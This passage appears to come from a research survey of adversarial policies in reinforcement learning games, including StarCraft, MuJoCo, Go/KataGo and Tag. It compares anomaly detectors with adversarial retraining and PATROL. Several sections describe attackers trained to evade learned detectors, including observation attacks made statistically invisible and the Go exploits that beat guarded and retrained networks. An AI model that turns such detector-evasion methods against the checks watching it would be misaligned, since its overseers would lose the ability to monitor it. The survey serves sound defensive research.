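The detector was almost perfect against the attacker that ignored it. Its AUC (which Guo and Huang call AUROC, applied here to whole games) was 1 in both StarCraft battles, 0.980 in Tag and 0.979 in foraging. In the larger battle, it detected the attacker within 10 of a possible 150 steps on average, with a false positive rate close to zero. Detection in Tag took longer relative to its 25-step games. StarCraft units have more than ten possible actions, and the network gives some of them tiny probabilities, so an attacker that picks one is easy to recognise. Tag has only five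 actions, which are almost equally likely at the start of a game.

Raising $\lambda$ made the attackers harder to detect. In StarCraft and Tag it also made them less harmful, because an attacker could escape detection only by playing much like the agent it had replaced. In Level-Based Foraging, however, one attacker did as much damage as the unconstrained attack while the detector caught it in only about 20% of games. The detector's AUC of 0.979 against an attacker not trained to evade it was therefore a very poor guide to what an evasive attacker could do.

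Kazari and colleagues suggest two reasons. The saboteur's observations may be only weakly related to its teammates' observations, so they can only vaguely predict what it would normally do, which leaves room for harmful choices. Alternatively, the task may need such precise cooperation that a small change in one agent's policy causes a large loss. In foraging, for instance, several agents may have to lift a heavy item together, so one that hangs back at the wrong moment can waste the others' effort.

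Both conditions can arise between opponents. Poker players can't see each other's cards, so many different bets look plausible, whereas the MuJoCo robots see each other's joints, which helps the defender. In competitive games, the counterpart of precise cooperation is a fragile victim. If the victim's policy fails in one narrow situation, an opponent may need only a few unusual moves to create it.

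Detection should otherwise be harder against opponents than in a team. The team's detectors compare the saboteur with the single policy it replaced, but a game-playing agent has to tolerate many kinds of normal opponent. A normal opponent also wins some games already, so an attacker only has to add to those wins, whereas a saboteur that behaves normally does no harm. The team experiments don't show whether false-alarm attacks work, because they count detections and the team doesn't change its behaviour after an alarm.

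### Saboteurs with continuous actions

In 2025, Kazari and colleagues ran a similar test on their detector for continuous actions, which scores each action by its distance from a predicted bell-shaped cloud. In each of four games, two of the attackers knew how the detector worked and could see its scores. Their reward was

$$r_t = -\Big(R_t + \lambda \sum_i |z^i_t - m|\Big),$$

where $m$ is the average score under normal play. An unusually high score costs the attacker as much as an unusually low one, because this detector looks for drift in both directions.

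The games were Multiwalker (five two-legged robots carry a package), a version of Tag, World Comm (a team of four chases an opponent that can hide in forests) and Pistonball (ten pistons push a ball). For each attack, the table gives the fall in team reward, as a share of the fall that the unconstrained attack caused, followed by the detector's AUC.

| Attack | Multiwalker | Tag | World Comm | Pistonball |
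|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 100%, 0.996 | 100%, 0.993 | 100%, 0.995 | 100%, 0.999 |
| Detector-aware, lower $\lambda$ | 89%, 0.929 | 99%, 0.988 | 90%, 0.992 | 91%, 0.907 |
| Detector-aware, higher $\lambda$ | 81%, 0.954 | 88%, 0.968 | 69%, 0.912 | 61%, 0.876 |
| Random actions | 66%, 0.995 | 91%, 0.843 | 66%, 0.677 | 18%, 0.997 |
| Small changes to normal actions | 32%, 0.674 | 31%, 0.653 | 27%, 0.884 | 9%, 0.581 |

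The detector did well on attackers trained against it, with AUCs between 0.876 and 0.992. In most of the games, it caught them about as quickly as it caught the unconstrained attack, which it detected in fewer than five steps. Kazari and colleagues conclude that only attacks with very limited impact can partly escape detection.

However, the random attacker's results cast doubt on that conclusion. In Tag it did more damage than the more cautious detector-aware attacker and was harder to detect, although it was untrained and used no information about the detector. In World Comm it did almost as much damage as that attacker and was barely detectable. The loss there was two-thirds of the worst loss in that game, though Kazari and colleagues call it negligible. In Multiwalker, doubling $\lambda$ made the detector-aware attacker less harmful and easier to detect. The detector-aware attackers were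 evidently far from the best response, so their high AUCs partly reflect poor attacks.

The reward may be the cause, because it penalizes the attacker for every departure from the average score, whereas the detector raises an alarm only when departures accumulate. Scores vary from step to step even in normal play. With five action dimensions, as in Tag, they average −2.5 with a standard deviation of about 1.6. A reward based on the detector's running total would have penalized only the behaviour that leads to alarms.

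### Attackers that alter what the victim sees

An attacker that can tamper with the victim's sensors can do things that an opponent in the game can't. In You Shall Not Pass, the blocker can only move its body, and the runner sees where it really is. A sensor attacker could make the runner see a blocker that isn't there. Experiments with such attackers test how well detectors cope with attempts to evade them, but they don't show what an opponent could achieve with legal moves.

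The illusory attacks of Franzmeyer and colleagues minimise the victim's reward subject to

$$D(\rho \,\|\, \rho_{\text{attack}}) \le \varepsilon,$$

where $\rho$ is the distribution of the victim's observations and actions over a whole episode without an attack, and $\rho_{\text{attack}}$ is the same with one. With $\varepsilon = 0$ the attack is statistically invisible. It can still do damage, as their simplest example demonstrates. An episode starts in state A a third of the time and in state B two-thirds of the time, and the victim must choose an action to suit the state. The attacker reports B whenever the truth is A, and reports A half the time when the truth is B. The victim still sees A in a third of episodes and B in two-thirds, but what it sees is true in only a third of them. Its expected reward falls from 1 to 1/6. An attacker that always lied would reduce the reward to 0, but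 it would also reverse the frequencies of A and B.

Franzmeyer and colleagues also built invisible attacks for four standard control tasks. The attacker shows the victim a mirror image of the true starting position, then simulates how that mirrored position would change in response to the victim's actions and shows it the results. If a pole is leaning right, the victim sees it leaning left, and all later observations obey the laws of physics. This works because the starting positions are symmetrical.

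They also trained attackers with a small allowance for detectability. These paid a penalty when a reported observation differed from what physics would predict from the previous report. The detector's own score was not part of the reward, but the researchers set the allowance to suit the detector's sensitivity in each task. The victim used a learned anomaly detector with a CUSUM rule, tuned to flag 3% of normal episodes. The older attack in this comparison also learns by reinforcement learning, but with no limit on detectability:

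| Task | Reward without attack | Older attack: reward, share flagged | Illusory attack: reward, share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −189 | −1,387, 100% | −980, 3.6% |
| CartPole | 500 | 9.3, 100% | 11.0, 3.7% |
| HalfCheetah | 2,595 | −1,644, 100% | −241, 0% |
| Hopper | 958 | −762, 95.6% | −261, 1.6% |

The illusory attacks did from two-thirds to nearly all of the damage the older attack did, and the detector flagged them about as often as normal episodes or less. In HalfCheetah, it flagged none of the attacked episodes and 3.1% of the normal ones. With a tighter limit on changes to each observation, the detector still caught the older attacks at least 76% of the time and the illusory ones at most 1.5% of the time. The mirror-image attack, which is completely invisible, was weak in one task, Hopper, where it reduced the reward only to 679.

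People also had trouble detecting illusory attacks. Ten students watched short videos of Pendulum and CartPole and marked any that looked different from an introductory video. They marked 34% of the normal videos and 32% of those with an illusory attack, but more than 80% of those with older attacks.

This is the clearest demonstration that an attacker can evade a good learned detector and still do most of its damage, but it depends on controlling what the victim sees. A Go player can't show its opponent a mirror image of the board, and a wrestler's contortions affect the real physics as well as what the other wrestler sees. Franzmeyer and colleagues also gave the attacker no credit for episodes that the detector flagged. This in effect assumes a perfect fallback, so a false-alarm attack could never have benefited the attacker.

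### A defense that responds to the alarm

Xiong, Eappen and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising*, tested a defense that responds to alarms. The detector is a recurrent network trained to reconstruct normal observations. If its reconstruction differs too much from the observation it receives, a second network, the denoiser, replaces the observation with an estimate of the true one. The victim's policy stays the same, and the defense intervenes only at the steps where the detector raises an alarm, so a false alarm does little harm. The defended victims kept at least 91% of their normal reward.

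The researchers trained two victims in each of five MuJoCo tasks and attacked each victim with four methods. They then repeated all 40 tests with versions of the attacks that took the defense into account. The defended victims' rewards changed by between −28% and +63% from the first round. The largest drop was in a four-legged robot's reward, from 3,516 to about 2,500. The defense still helped a great deal, since the original attack had reduced the robot's reward to 603 when it was undefended.

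The victim did better against the informed attacker than against the uninformed one in 23 of the 40 tests, which makes the results less reassuring than they look. An attacker that knows about a defense can always repeat its old attack, so it should do no worse than before, apart from chance. Xiong and colleagues explain that fooling the policy and the detector at once is hard, and that both of the defense's networks have a random component. If so, the tests measured the difficulty of the optimisation as well as the strength of the defense.

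The attack may also contain a mistake. The main text describes an attacker that tries to shrink the gap between the altered observation and the detector's reconstruction of it, which would prevent alarms. In the appendix, the attacker instead maximises the distance between that reconstruction and the *true* observation. Because the altered observation must stay close to the true one, this tends to widen the gap that the detector measures. If the experiments followed the appendix, three of the four methods tended to make an alarm more likely. The fourth method doesn't use this term and instead trains an attacker by reinforcement learning against the whole defended victim, so it is the cleanest test of the four. It changed rewards by between −16% and +17%. This attacker left the victim better off in half of its ten tests, which suggests that its training did not reach a best response.

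### Measuring stealth after the attack

*Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker trained to choose at each step which member of a team to deceive and which mistake to provoke. It then alters that member's observation to cause the mistake. "Adaptive" refers to the choice of target. The attacker is rewarded only for the damage it causes and does not adapt to a detector.

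Chen and colleagues afterwards measured the attack's stealth with the 2023 detector by Kazari and colleagues. They report the detector's F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of attacks caught, and is 1 for a perfect detector. Across eight environments, the detector scored between 0.36 and 0.71 against this attack, compared with 0.57 to 0.92 against four earlier ones. It had AUCs of 0.979 or more against another attack, so it did much worse against this one, which had never trained against it, although F1 and AUC are not directly comparable.

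The two lowest scores came from the two largest StarCraft battles. In one of these, where the victim's team had 27 units, the attack cut the team's win rate from 94% to 28%. The attack can move from unit to unit, while the detector averages each unit's behaviour separately, so no single unit has to look abnormal for long. An opposing football team could also spread its odd behaviour across its players, which a lone opponent can't do.

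### Opponents that stay close to normal play

*Rethinking Adversarial Policies* (2023) returns to opponents that use legal moves, and limits how far the attacker's policy can depart from a normal one. If the total variation distance between the two policies is at most $\varepsilon$ in every state, the distributions of states that the game visits differ by at most

$$\frac{2\gamma\varepsilon}{1-\gamma},$$

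where the difference is the sum of the absolute gaps in probability over all states. An attacker within a tight limit therefore produces games that look much like normal ones.

The guarantee weakens quickly as the limit loosens. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the difference is at most about 0.2. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the bound is 1.98, close to the maximum possible difference of 2 between any two distributions, so the games could look almost entirely different. The limit applies to the opponent's policy rather than to a detector's score, so an attacker that stays within it may be giving up moves that a real detector would not flag.

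Nearly all the trained attackers in this section practised freely before anyone judged their behaviour. A real opponent may not be able to do this without its own copy of the victim. *Identity Concealment Games* (2021) considers a hostile player in a zero-sum game who would soon reveal its identity by exploring. It gives an algorithm that learns a near-optimal policy using only games played in an average player's style.

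### A guarded Go program

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* describes attacks on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. The attacks used only legal moves, and the researchers trained one of the attackers against a defended version of KataGo. A game of Go ends when both players pass. Under the computer rules that KataGo trained on, an area surrounded by one player's stones doesn't count as that player's territory if enemy stones remain inside it, even if a human player would consider those stones dead. The first attacker left a few weak stones in KataGo's territory, waited for KataGo to pass, then passed as well and won on points. This worked almost every time when KataGo played without search, choosing moves directly from its network without looking ahead.

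The researchers then added a guard to KataGo's code that stops it from passing unless it has no legal moves left or can play only inside its own "pass-alive" territory. An opponent can't capture pass-alive stones even if their owner passes every turn. The guard also stops KataGo from filling in this territory. This hand-written rule made the first attacker lose every game. It also made KataGo slightly weaker, as the guarded version won 456 of 1,000 games against the unguarded one.

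This guard checks the board and forbids one kind of move, whoever the opponent is. Unlike a learned detector, it doesn't observe the opponent's style, calculate how abnormal a game is, or raise an alarm above some threshold. The researchers could write it only because they already knew how the first attack worked. A new attacker doesn't have to evade a guard like this and can look for a different weakness instead.

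The researchers repeated the attack on the guarded program. They trained a new attacker first against an early version of KataGo with the guard and no search, then against stronger versions, and finally against versions that searched further ahead. The attacker gets KataGo to build a large group of stones in a ring, then captures the whole group. It won all 1,048 games against the guarded program without search. When KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, which makes it much stronger than any human player, the attacker still won 1,007 of 1,052 games, or 95.7%. It won 97.3% of games against the unguarded program with the same amount of search, so it wasn't relying on a fault in the guard.

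The first attack took 20.4 days of computing on a single V100 graphics processor. The second took 2,223 days, which is about a hundred times as much and about 14% of the computing that went into KataGo itself. The guard doesn't explain all of the increase, because much of the extra training was against versions of KataGo that used search.

A learned detector might have caught the cyclic attacker, which plays badly enough to lose to human amateurs and so probably produces games that look unusual beside those of strong players. But the exploit doesn't depend on weak play elsewhere on the board. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, studied the attacker's games and used the same strategy without a computer's help to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. To stop that player, a detector might have to recognise the ring of stones itself.

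KataGo's win estimate would give no useful warning, because it typically stays above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before KataGo loses the ring. Its network activations are more promising. The researchers compared cyclic positions with almost identical ones in which the ring was broken, and found strong differences in a few channels of one layer. A defender could build a detector on those channels, but the researchers were able to find them only because they already had the attack.

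The guard also introduced a new weakness. Go positions sometimes contain a seki, a standoff in which whoever plays first in the shared space loses stones, so both players should leave it alone. When the guarded KataGo has no other useful moves left, it isn't allowed to pass and has to play there. The researchers trained another attacker against the guarded program, starting from an early KataGo network. It learned to set up these standoffs and won consistently. In one such position, the unguarded program passes and wins by 8.5 points, while the guarded program gives up its stones and loses by 25.5. The attacker had learned to exploit the defense itself, and it lost to the unguarded program. This isn't a false-alarm attack, because the guard is always on.

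## Adversarial retraining against newly trained attackers

Unlike KataGo's guard, which restricted one kind of move, adversarial retraining changes the network itself. The network trains in games against attackers or on positions they create. This works well against the attackers used in the retraining. Since 2019, researchers have trained new attackers against retrained victims in simulated robot games, Go and StarCraft.

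### One round of retraining in You Shall Not Pass

In 2019, Gleave and colleagues retrained the runner in two ways, using the same procedure they had used to train their attackers. One runner practised only against the adversarial blocker. The other faced either that blocker or the normal one, chosen at random at the start of each game. Both learned to deal with the known adversary, whose win rate fell from 87% to about 10%.

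The first runner forgot how to play against the normal blocker, a common problem when a neural network trains only on new material. Mixed training largely avoided this, but the normal blocker still won 57% of games, up from 48%. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the original runner may have relied on cues that help against a normal blocker but are easy to manipulate. If so, a runner that learns to ignore those cues may lose some ordinary skill.

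Gleave and colleagues then repeated the attack on both retrained runners. The new adversaries won at least as often as the first one had, but they did so by lying flat on the ground and tripping the runner instead of making it fall without contact. Gleave and colleagues take this as a sign that retraining protects against attacks that only confuse the victim, and they expected further retraining to help.

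The new adversaries also beat the original runner, so it was already vulnerable to tripping before it was retrained. The first attacker had found a different weakness. A defender who retrains against the first attack found therefore learns little about how many other attacks remain.

Retraining against a stronger attacker might make the victim more robust. In *Imitating Opponent to Win*, Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2022) train a second network to imitate the victim while the attacker is still learning. The attacker uses the imitator to anticipate the victim's moves, including in situations it has rarely met. In the four MuJoCo games, these attackers won or tied significantly more often than earlier ones. Bui and colleagues report that victims retrained against these attackers became substantially more resilient to adversarial policies from several methods. This is a broader test than using a single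 known attacker, but the tripping blockers show why a test should also include attackers trained after the victim's retraining.

### KataGo's training on cyclic positions

Go is a harder test of retraining because KataGo is far stronger than any human and its developer was already trying to remove its weakness to the cyclic attack. In this attack, KataGo builds a ring of stones and then loses the whole group. Since December 2022, KataGo's public training run has started some of its self-play games from hand-written positions that already contain such groups. The share of these games was 0.08% at first and rose to a few tenths of a percent as online players found more variants of the attack.

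After adversarial retraining, the May 2023 network beat the original attacker in 94.1% of 2,000 games even without search, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*, a website about the attacks. But *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* reports that the attacker began to win again after another 1,155 GPU-days of training (days of computing on one V100 graphics processor).

How often it won depended on how much KataGo searched. Search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions KataGo examines before each move. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that 64 visits are enough for superhuman play. They attacked two later KataGo networks, from December 2023 and May 2024. Their attackers used 600 visits per move and could query the victim's network to predict its replies, but couldn't see its weights.

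The table gives the results for each network. The percentage after each attacker is its training compute as a share of the victim's, including the compute used to train any earlier attacker it started from.

| KataGo network | Attacker | Win rate with less search | Win rate with more search |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, before retraining | Original cyclic (10%) | 97% at 4,096 visits | 72% at 10 million |
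| May 2023 | Original, trained further (13%) | 47% at 4,096 | 17.5% at 100,000 |
| December 2023 | New cyclic (13%) | 65% at 4,096 | 27% at 65,536 |
| December 2023 | "Gift" (6%) | 91% at 512 | Less effective |
| May 2024 | New cyclic (9%) | 75% at 4,096 | 56% at 65,536 |

The 17.5% figure comes from 40 games, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 33%. Each row has a different attacker, so the rising win rates at 4,096 visits don't show that KataGo was getting weaker. The attacker trained against the May 2024 network beat the December 2023 network in 35% of games at 65,536 visits, compared with 27% for the attacker trained specifically against the December 2023 network.

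In the gift attack, which doesn't use a ring, the attacker arranges the stones so that KataGo needlessly gives up two of its own, as if it could then capture one back. The rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture, which brings one of the attacker's dead groups back to life. KataGo trained with this rule, and one of its network's inputs marks the moves it forbids. Older networks also evaluated these positions wrongly when KataGo's developer checked them, so this weakness, like tripping in You Shall Not Pass, seems to have existed before anyone looked for it.

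In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from both December attacks to its training. By May, the gift attacker's win rate had dropped from 91% to zero wins in 200 games, and the cyclic attacker's from 65% to 3%. Tseng and colleagues then trained the 2023 attacker against the May network. After 293 GPU-days, it was winning most of its games, even when the network used 65,536 visits, about a thousand times the search superhuman play requires. The attacker was still improving when they stopped training it.

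KataGo's main run had used about 18,400 GPU-days since it began practising cyclic positions, though nearly all of that went on ordinary self-play. Someone who already has an older attack can update it with fairly little compute. Training an attacker from scratch takes much more, as the 2023 attacker took 3,378 GPU-days.

The extra training did make attacks harder. The cyclic attacker for the December 2023 network built almost the same shape inside the ring every time, whereas the original attacker varied it. Tseng and colleagues suspect that retraining had left attackers fewer ways to win.

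### Nine rounds of attack and defense

To protect KataGo's ordinary strength, its developer gave cyclic positions only a tiny share of the training. Tseng and colleagues also tested a defense that devoted more of the training to the attack. Starting from the June 2022 network and the original attacker, they trained the victim against the latest attacker, then trained the attacker against the new victim, and repeated this nine times. The victim played 18% of its training games against the attacker and the rest against itself. In preliminary tests, a much larger share of games against the attacker weakened the victim's normal play, and a much smaller share slowed its progress.

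Each victim soon won more than 95% of its games against the latest attacker at 256 visits. It also kept beating the earlier attackers, probably because its training data still included games from every previous round. Each time, the attacker then found another kind of cyclic position. In one round it put a very large group inside the ring, and in others a small group or one that involved repeated captures.

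The nine rounds of defense took 282 GPU-days and the nine rounds of attack took 5,114, about 18 times as much. In the fourth round, the victim needed 8 GPU-days to adapt and the attacker needed 1,195 to respond. Tseng and colleagues think a better training schedule would have saved about 420 of those 1,195. Defending against a known attack therefore takes little compute. Finding attacks to train on takes much more, and a defender who retrains in rounds has to include that compute in the total for the defense.

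The last attacker still won 59% of games against the ninth victim when the victim used 4,096 visits and 42% when it used 65,536, although the attacker had never trained against a victim using more than 512. But this attacker had trained alongside the victim through all nine rounds, which an outsider could not do. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained another attacker that had never played the first eight retrained victims. It started from an early version of the original attacker that could beat KataGo only when KataGo used very little search.

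At 512 visits, this newly trained attacker won 81% of games. It gets the victim to build a ring with several connections that are normally very secure, then threatens to cut one. By defending the connection, the victim fills its own last free point, and the attacker can then capture the entire ring on the next move.

Training the fresh attacker took 1,401 GPU-days, about a third of the roughly 4,400 used for the nine rounds of retraining it defeated, counting the eight new attackers the victim trained against. The attacker used less than 5% of the victim's total of 28,296 GPU-days, but that figure understates the attack's compute relative to the defense because the total includes 21,681 GPU-days of ordinary KataGo training.

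When the victim searched more, at 4,096 visits, the fresh attacker won only 4% of games. Another new attacker, which started from the finished original one, performed similarly, winning 91% at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096. Once the original attacker could beat the June 2022 network at low visits, it learned fairly quickly to beat it at high visits too, so the retrained victim was harder to attack when it searched more. With less search, the nine rounds of retraining helped very little. The fresh attacker was winning over 60% of games at 256 visits after 500 GPU-days, sooner than the original attacker had learned to exploit the undefended network.

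It is unclear how much security the 4% figure represents. The last attacker's 42% win rate at 65,536 visits shows that the victim has weaknesses search doesn't fix. Progress in training is also hard to predict. The original attacker made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days, then abruptly found a strategy that worked against deep search. The fresh attacker had stalled when its training ended, and Tseng and colleagues couldn't tell whether it would have made a similar leap with more training.

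The retraining also made the victim weaker in ordinary play, as it had in You Shall Not Pass. With both sides at 4,096 visits, the June 2022 network won 66% of games against the victim retrained through all nine rounds.

*Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026) describes a similar contest between programs that control robots. Attackers and defenders revised their code over eight generations instead of retraining a network, in one run with simulated driving and another with a humanoid robot. New attacks beat earlier defenses, countermeasures recovered some of the losses, and some failures persisted throughout. By the fifth and sixth generations, the attackers were targeting the new defense itself. One run per platform is not enough to show which side would win in the long term.

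### Why retraining generalises poorly in Go

Human players can learn from a short explanation to stop cyclic attacks by capturing the attacker's group inside the ring before the attacker captures the ring. Tseng and colleagues judge that someone who could stop one variant would almost certainly stop them all, but KataGo had to learn each new variant separately. KataGo's developer, commenting on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the study, agreed that the newly trained attacker's strategy was still a cyclic attack and cautioned against reading much into the variant that one attacker happens to find. Most of this retraining therefore targeted a single weakness without removing it.

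In early 2023 the developer had offered an explanation in a comment on a LessWrong post, *Go has been un-solved*. A group of stones survives only while it has liberties, the empty points next to it. A network could estimate liberties with a simple procedure that passes information from stone to stone, which would be right in more than 99.9% of cases. Self-play would then do little to train the network towards a more accurate method. The developer was over 70% confident that the cause was a shortage of examples combined with the convolutional design of KataGo's network, which builds up its representation of the board from small neighbouring areas.

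Tseng and colleagues tested the second part of the explanation by training a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. With 32,768 visits, the program played at about the level of top humans. A cyclic attacker trained against it won 78% of games at 65,536 visits. The original attacker, which was not trained against it, won 2.5% at 512 visits. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) describes a network that combines convolutional and transformer designs. Tseng and colleagues report that this network is more robust than a purely convolutional one but still vulnerable to some cyclic positions.

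The convolutional design is therefore not the whole cause, which makes the shortage of examples a more likely explanation. Tseng and colleagues think self-play itself may be the problem, because a program never loses a game through a blind spot that its opponent shares. They suggest faster ways of generating varied attacks, and defenses that keep updating the victim while an attacker is still learning to exploit it.

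All these Go results concern networks released up to May 2024. That month, KataGo's developer began releasing stronger networks with a larger design, which Tseng and colleagues did not attack.

### When rounds of retraining go in circles

Even with perfect training, alternating between attack and defense may never settle. In *PATROL*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2023) demonstrate this with matching pennies, in which each player shows heads or tails and the victim wins if the coins match. If the victim favours tails, the attacker learns always to play heads. Retraining teaches the victim to play heads too, so the attacker switches to tails, the victim follows, and the cycle repeats. Each retrained victim always beats the previous attacker but loses every game to the next one. The secure policy is to play heads or tails at random with equal probability, but a victim that always trains on the latest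 attacker never learns it.

Guo and colleagues also ran ten rounds in You Shall Not Pass, Pong, and StarCraft II, and the win rates didn't settle in any of them. KataGo's retrained victims avoided the simplest version of this cycle because they kept beating earlier attackers. A defender therefore has a reason to keep old opponents in the training data, or to train against many from the start.

Czempin and Gleave (2022) tested the second approach in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*. Their victim trains against $n$ opponents that differ only in the random numbers used to initialise their networks. Training alternates between improving the opponents against a fixed victim and improving the victim against all of them. Each opponent trains for as many steps as the victim, so the total is $n + 1$ times the victim's steps.

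The experiments used two small games. In Laser Tag, two players on a grid score by hitting each other with a beam. In Simple Push, one player knows which of two landmarks is the real target and tries to keep the other player away from it. The victims trained for 25 million steps and the attackers for 50 million. In Laser Tag, attackers needed fewer than 15 million steps on average to start winning against victims trained by ordinary self-play, though some victims were hard to beat.

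Population training made the victims more robust in both games. In Laser Tag, Czempin and Gleave tried populations of 20, 40, 60 and 80, and attackers generally needed more steps to beat victims from the larger populations, although the results were noisy. In Simple Push, attackers no longer did better than the victims' ordinary opponents, and using more than two opponents in the population made no significant difference. Simple Push is a limited test, because the attack had failed even against victims trained by ordinary self-play until the researchers added a channel for the players to send each other meaningless signals.

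With 80 opponents, the defender uses about 2 billion training steps to resist an attacker that uses 50 million. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much compute the attacker has. The opponents can train in parallel, which saves time but not compute. For KataGo, even a population of 20 would multiply the training compute by 21 if every opponent trained as long as KataGo itself. A population of weaker opponents that takes less compute to train might help, but these experiments didn't test one.

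### PATROL and its guarantee

PATROL, the method that Guo and colleagues propose, aims directly for an equilibrium. It keeps $K$ candidate policies for each side. In every iteration, it finds the candidate on the other side that does most damage to each policy, then trains the policy against that candidate. When training ends, the candidates play each other and the strongest on each side become the final policies $\pi_1^*$ and $\pi_2^*$. If $V$ is the first player's expected reward, the theorem states that

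$$V(\pi_1, \pi_2^*) - \varepsilon \;\le\; V(\pi_1^*, \pi_2^*) \;\le\; V(\pi_1^*, \pi_2) + \varepsilon$$

for all policies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$. The right-hand inequality is the security guarantee. Whatever policy $\pi_2$ an attacker trains, the first player earns at least what it earns against $\pi_2^*$, minus a small error $\varepsilon$.

The theorem covers zero-sum games in which two players move simultaneously. Guo and colleagues say it doesn't apply to turn-based games such as Go and poker, although the method could still be used there as a defense, but without a guarantee. The theorem also assumes a smooth value function that a neural network can approximate closely, and a learning rate within certain bounds.

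The proof also assumes that $K$ is large enough for the most damaging candidate to be a true best response, which is a much harder condition to meet. In the main experiments $K$ was 2, so the "strongest opponent" was only the better of two candidates. Guo and colleagues found that adding a third made little difference to results against one self-play policy, but that doesn't show that either population contained a best response. The theorem therefore doesn't certify the policies they tested.

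The guarantee also does not specify a win rate. In You Shall Not Pass, PATROL's policy for one side won 24% of games against its policy for the other. Even if both policies were at equilibrium, the weaker side could count on winning only about a quarter of its games, because the game favours the other side.

PATROL found the known equilibrium in all seven toy games, while the other methods often failed to converge. Guo and colleagues then trained new attackers against PATROL's policies in the four MuJoCo games, Pong and StarCraft II, using the original attack method and a stronger one. These attackers won less often than attackers trained against self-play victims, though the difference was small in Sumo Ants. They also no longer behaved strangely. Training PATROL's policies took 1.8 times as long as self-play, far less than training a large population would take.

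PATROL didn't make its policy worse against normal opponents either. In Kick and Defend, one of the published normal players won 52% of games against a self-play policy but only 12% against PATROL's policy.

In every game, the new attackers won less often against a PATROL policy than that policy's own training partner did. Guo and colleagues see this as evidence for the guarantee, but it also shows that the attackers were weaker than they could have been. An attacker could in principle have learned the partner's policy, so the best response must win at least as often as the partner did. A fairer test would start an attacker from the training partner and see whether further training improved it.

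### Retraining against bystanders in StarCraft

Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, attacked a PATROL victim in a StarCraft II battle with one soldier on each side. Their attackers belong to neither army and don't fight, but learn to move in ways that make the victim lose. The PATROL victim won 98% of its games without an attack and 82% under attack. After the researchers changed the number of attackers and retrained them, the victim won only 38%. The theorem covers a single opponent in a zero-sum game, so this result doesn't contradict it, but it shows how much protection can disappear when an attacker steps outside those conditions.

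Peng and colleagues also tried plain retraining in a larger battle, where the victims control a whole team. They name different maps in their text and in the caption of their results table. The victims practised against three bystanders with fixed policies. Their win rate under attack rose from 0% to 80%, but without an attack it fell from 95% to 35%. Even if the attackers never train again, this retraining raises the victims' overall win rate only if they face these attackers in more than about 43% of their games.

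## Detection with fallback and retraining compared

You Shall Not Pass appears to be the only competitive game in which researchers have tested both masking and retraining on the same victim. The table shows the share of games each blocker won, and a blank means nobody has published a result.

| Runner | Normal blocker | Known adversary | Adversary trained against this runner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 47% | 86% | 86% |
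| Always masked | 78% | 1% | |
| Retrained against both blockers | 57% | about 10% | about 88% |

The original runner's two figures are the same because the known adversary trained against it. The 88% comes from slides in which Gleave and colleagues don't specify which of their two retrained runners it describes. It should be roughly right for either, since new adversaries did about equally well against both.

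A detector that triggers the mask combines the first two rows. If it recognised every blocker at the first step, the normal blocker would win 47% of games and the known adversary 1%, both better results for the runner than mixed retraining gives. It would still match retraining if it wrongly triggered the mask in up to 32% of games against the normal blocker and missed up to about 10% of attacks. The Kick and Defend detector missed 8% to 10% of attacks and had far fewer false alarms, so a similar detector would just match retraining, provided it decided before the runner began to fall.

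Results against an adaptive attacker belong in the last column, which shows a bad result for retraining and none for masking or for a runner with a detector. For the runner with a detector, we know only that its worst-case opponent wins at least 47% of games, because the normal blocker already wins that many.

The two defenses can also be combined by using the retrained runner as the fallback instead of the mask. The normal blocker would then win 57% of games after a false alarm, instead of 78%, and the known adversary would win 10% after a correct alarm, instead of 1%. Even without a detector, a runner that chose at random between the original and retrained policies before each game could guarantee a win in about 48% of games against these two blockers, compared with 43% if it chose between the original policy and the mask. Nobody appears to have tested the combined defense, and it would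 still be vulnerable to the attack that beats the retrained runner 88% of the time.

### Costs and unfamiliar attacks

The mask needs no training, and a detector needs fairly little. The Kick and Defend detector used 9,000 games averaging 240 steps, or about 2.2 million steps in all, whereas Gleave and colleagues retrained the runner with the same 20-million-step procedure they used for their attackers. A detector also leaves the main policy unchanged, so earlier safety checks on that policy remain valid until an alarm sounds. Retraining changes the victim's play everywhere, so the developer has to check all of it again. Against the normal blocker, retraining weakens the runner by about ten percentage points in every game, while the mask weakens it by 31 points but only after a false alarm.

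Less is known about how much compute the attacker needs. In Go, new attackers have beaten retrained victims after using about 5% to 26% of the victim's training compute. No comparable figure exists for a victim with a detector and fallback.

Tseng and colleagues propose three measures of robustness that would suit both defenses. A victim is "human robust" if an opponent can't make it commit losing blunders that a human would avoid. Training-compute robustness is how much training an attacker needs to beat the victim, and inference-compute robustness is how well the victim overcomes its weaknesses by using more compute during play. KataGo's retrained networks fail on the first measure and do somewhat better on the other two.

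A retrained victim loses to an unfamiliar attack because it keeps playing its usual policy. A victim with a detector can lose because the detector misses the attack, or because it catches the attack and switches to a fallback that doesn't help. The second failure could happen with the blockers that learned to trip the retrained runner. They lie flat on the ground, so a detector trained on the original adversary might well flag them, but the mask would then hide the body that the runner is about to trip over. The slides report a 76% win rate for one such blocker against the original runner, which can see it. Running the same blocker against the masked runner would be a simple experiment that needs no new training, yet there seems to be no published result.

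### Whether detection is easier than robustness

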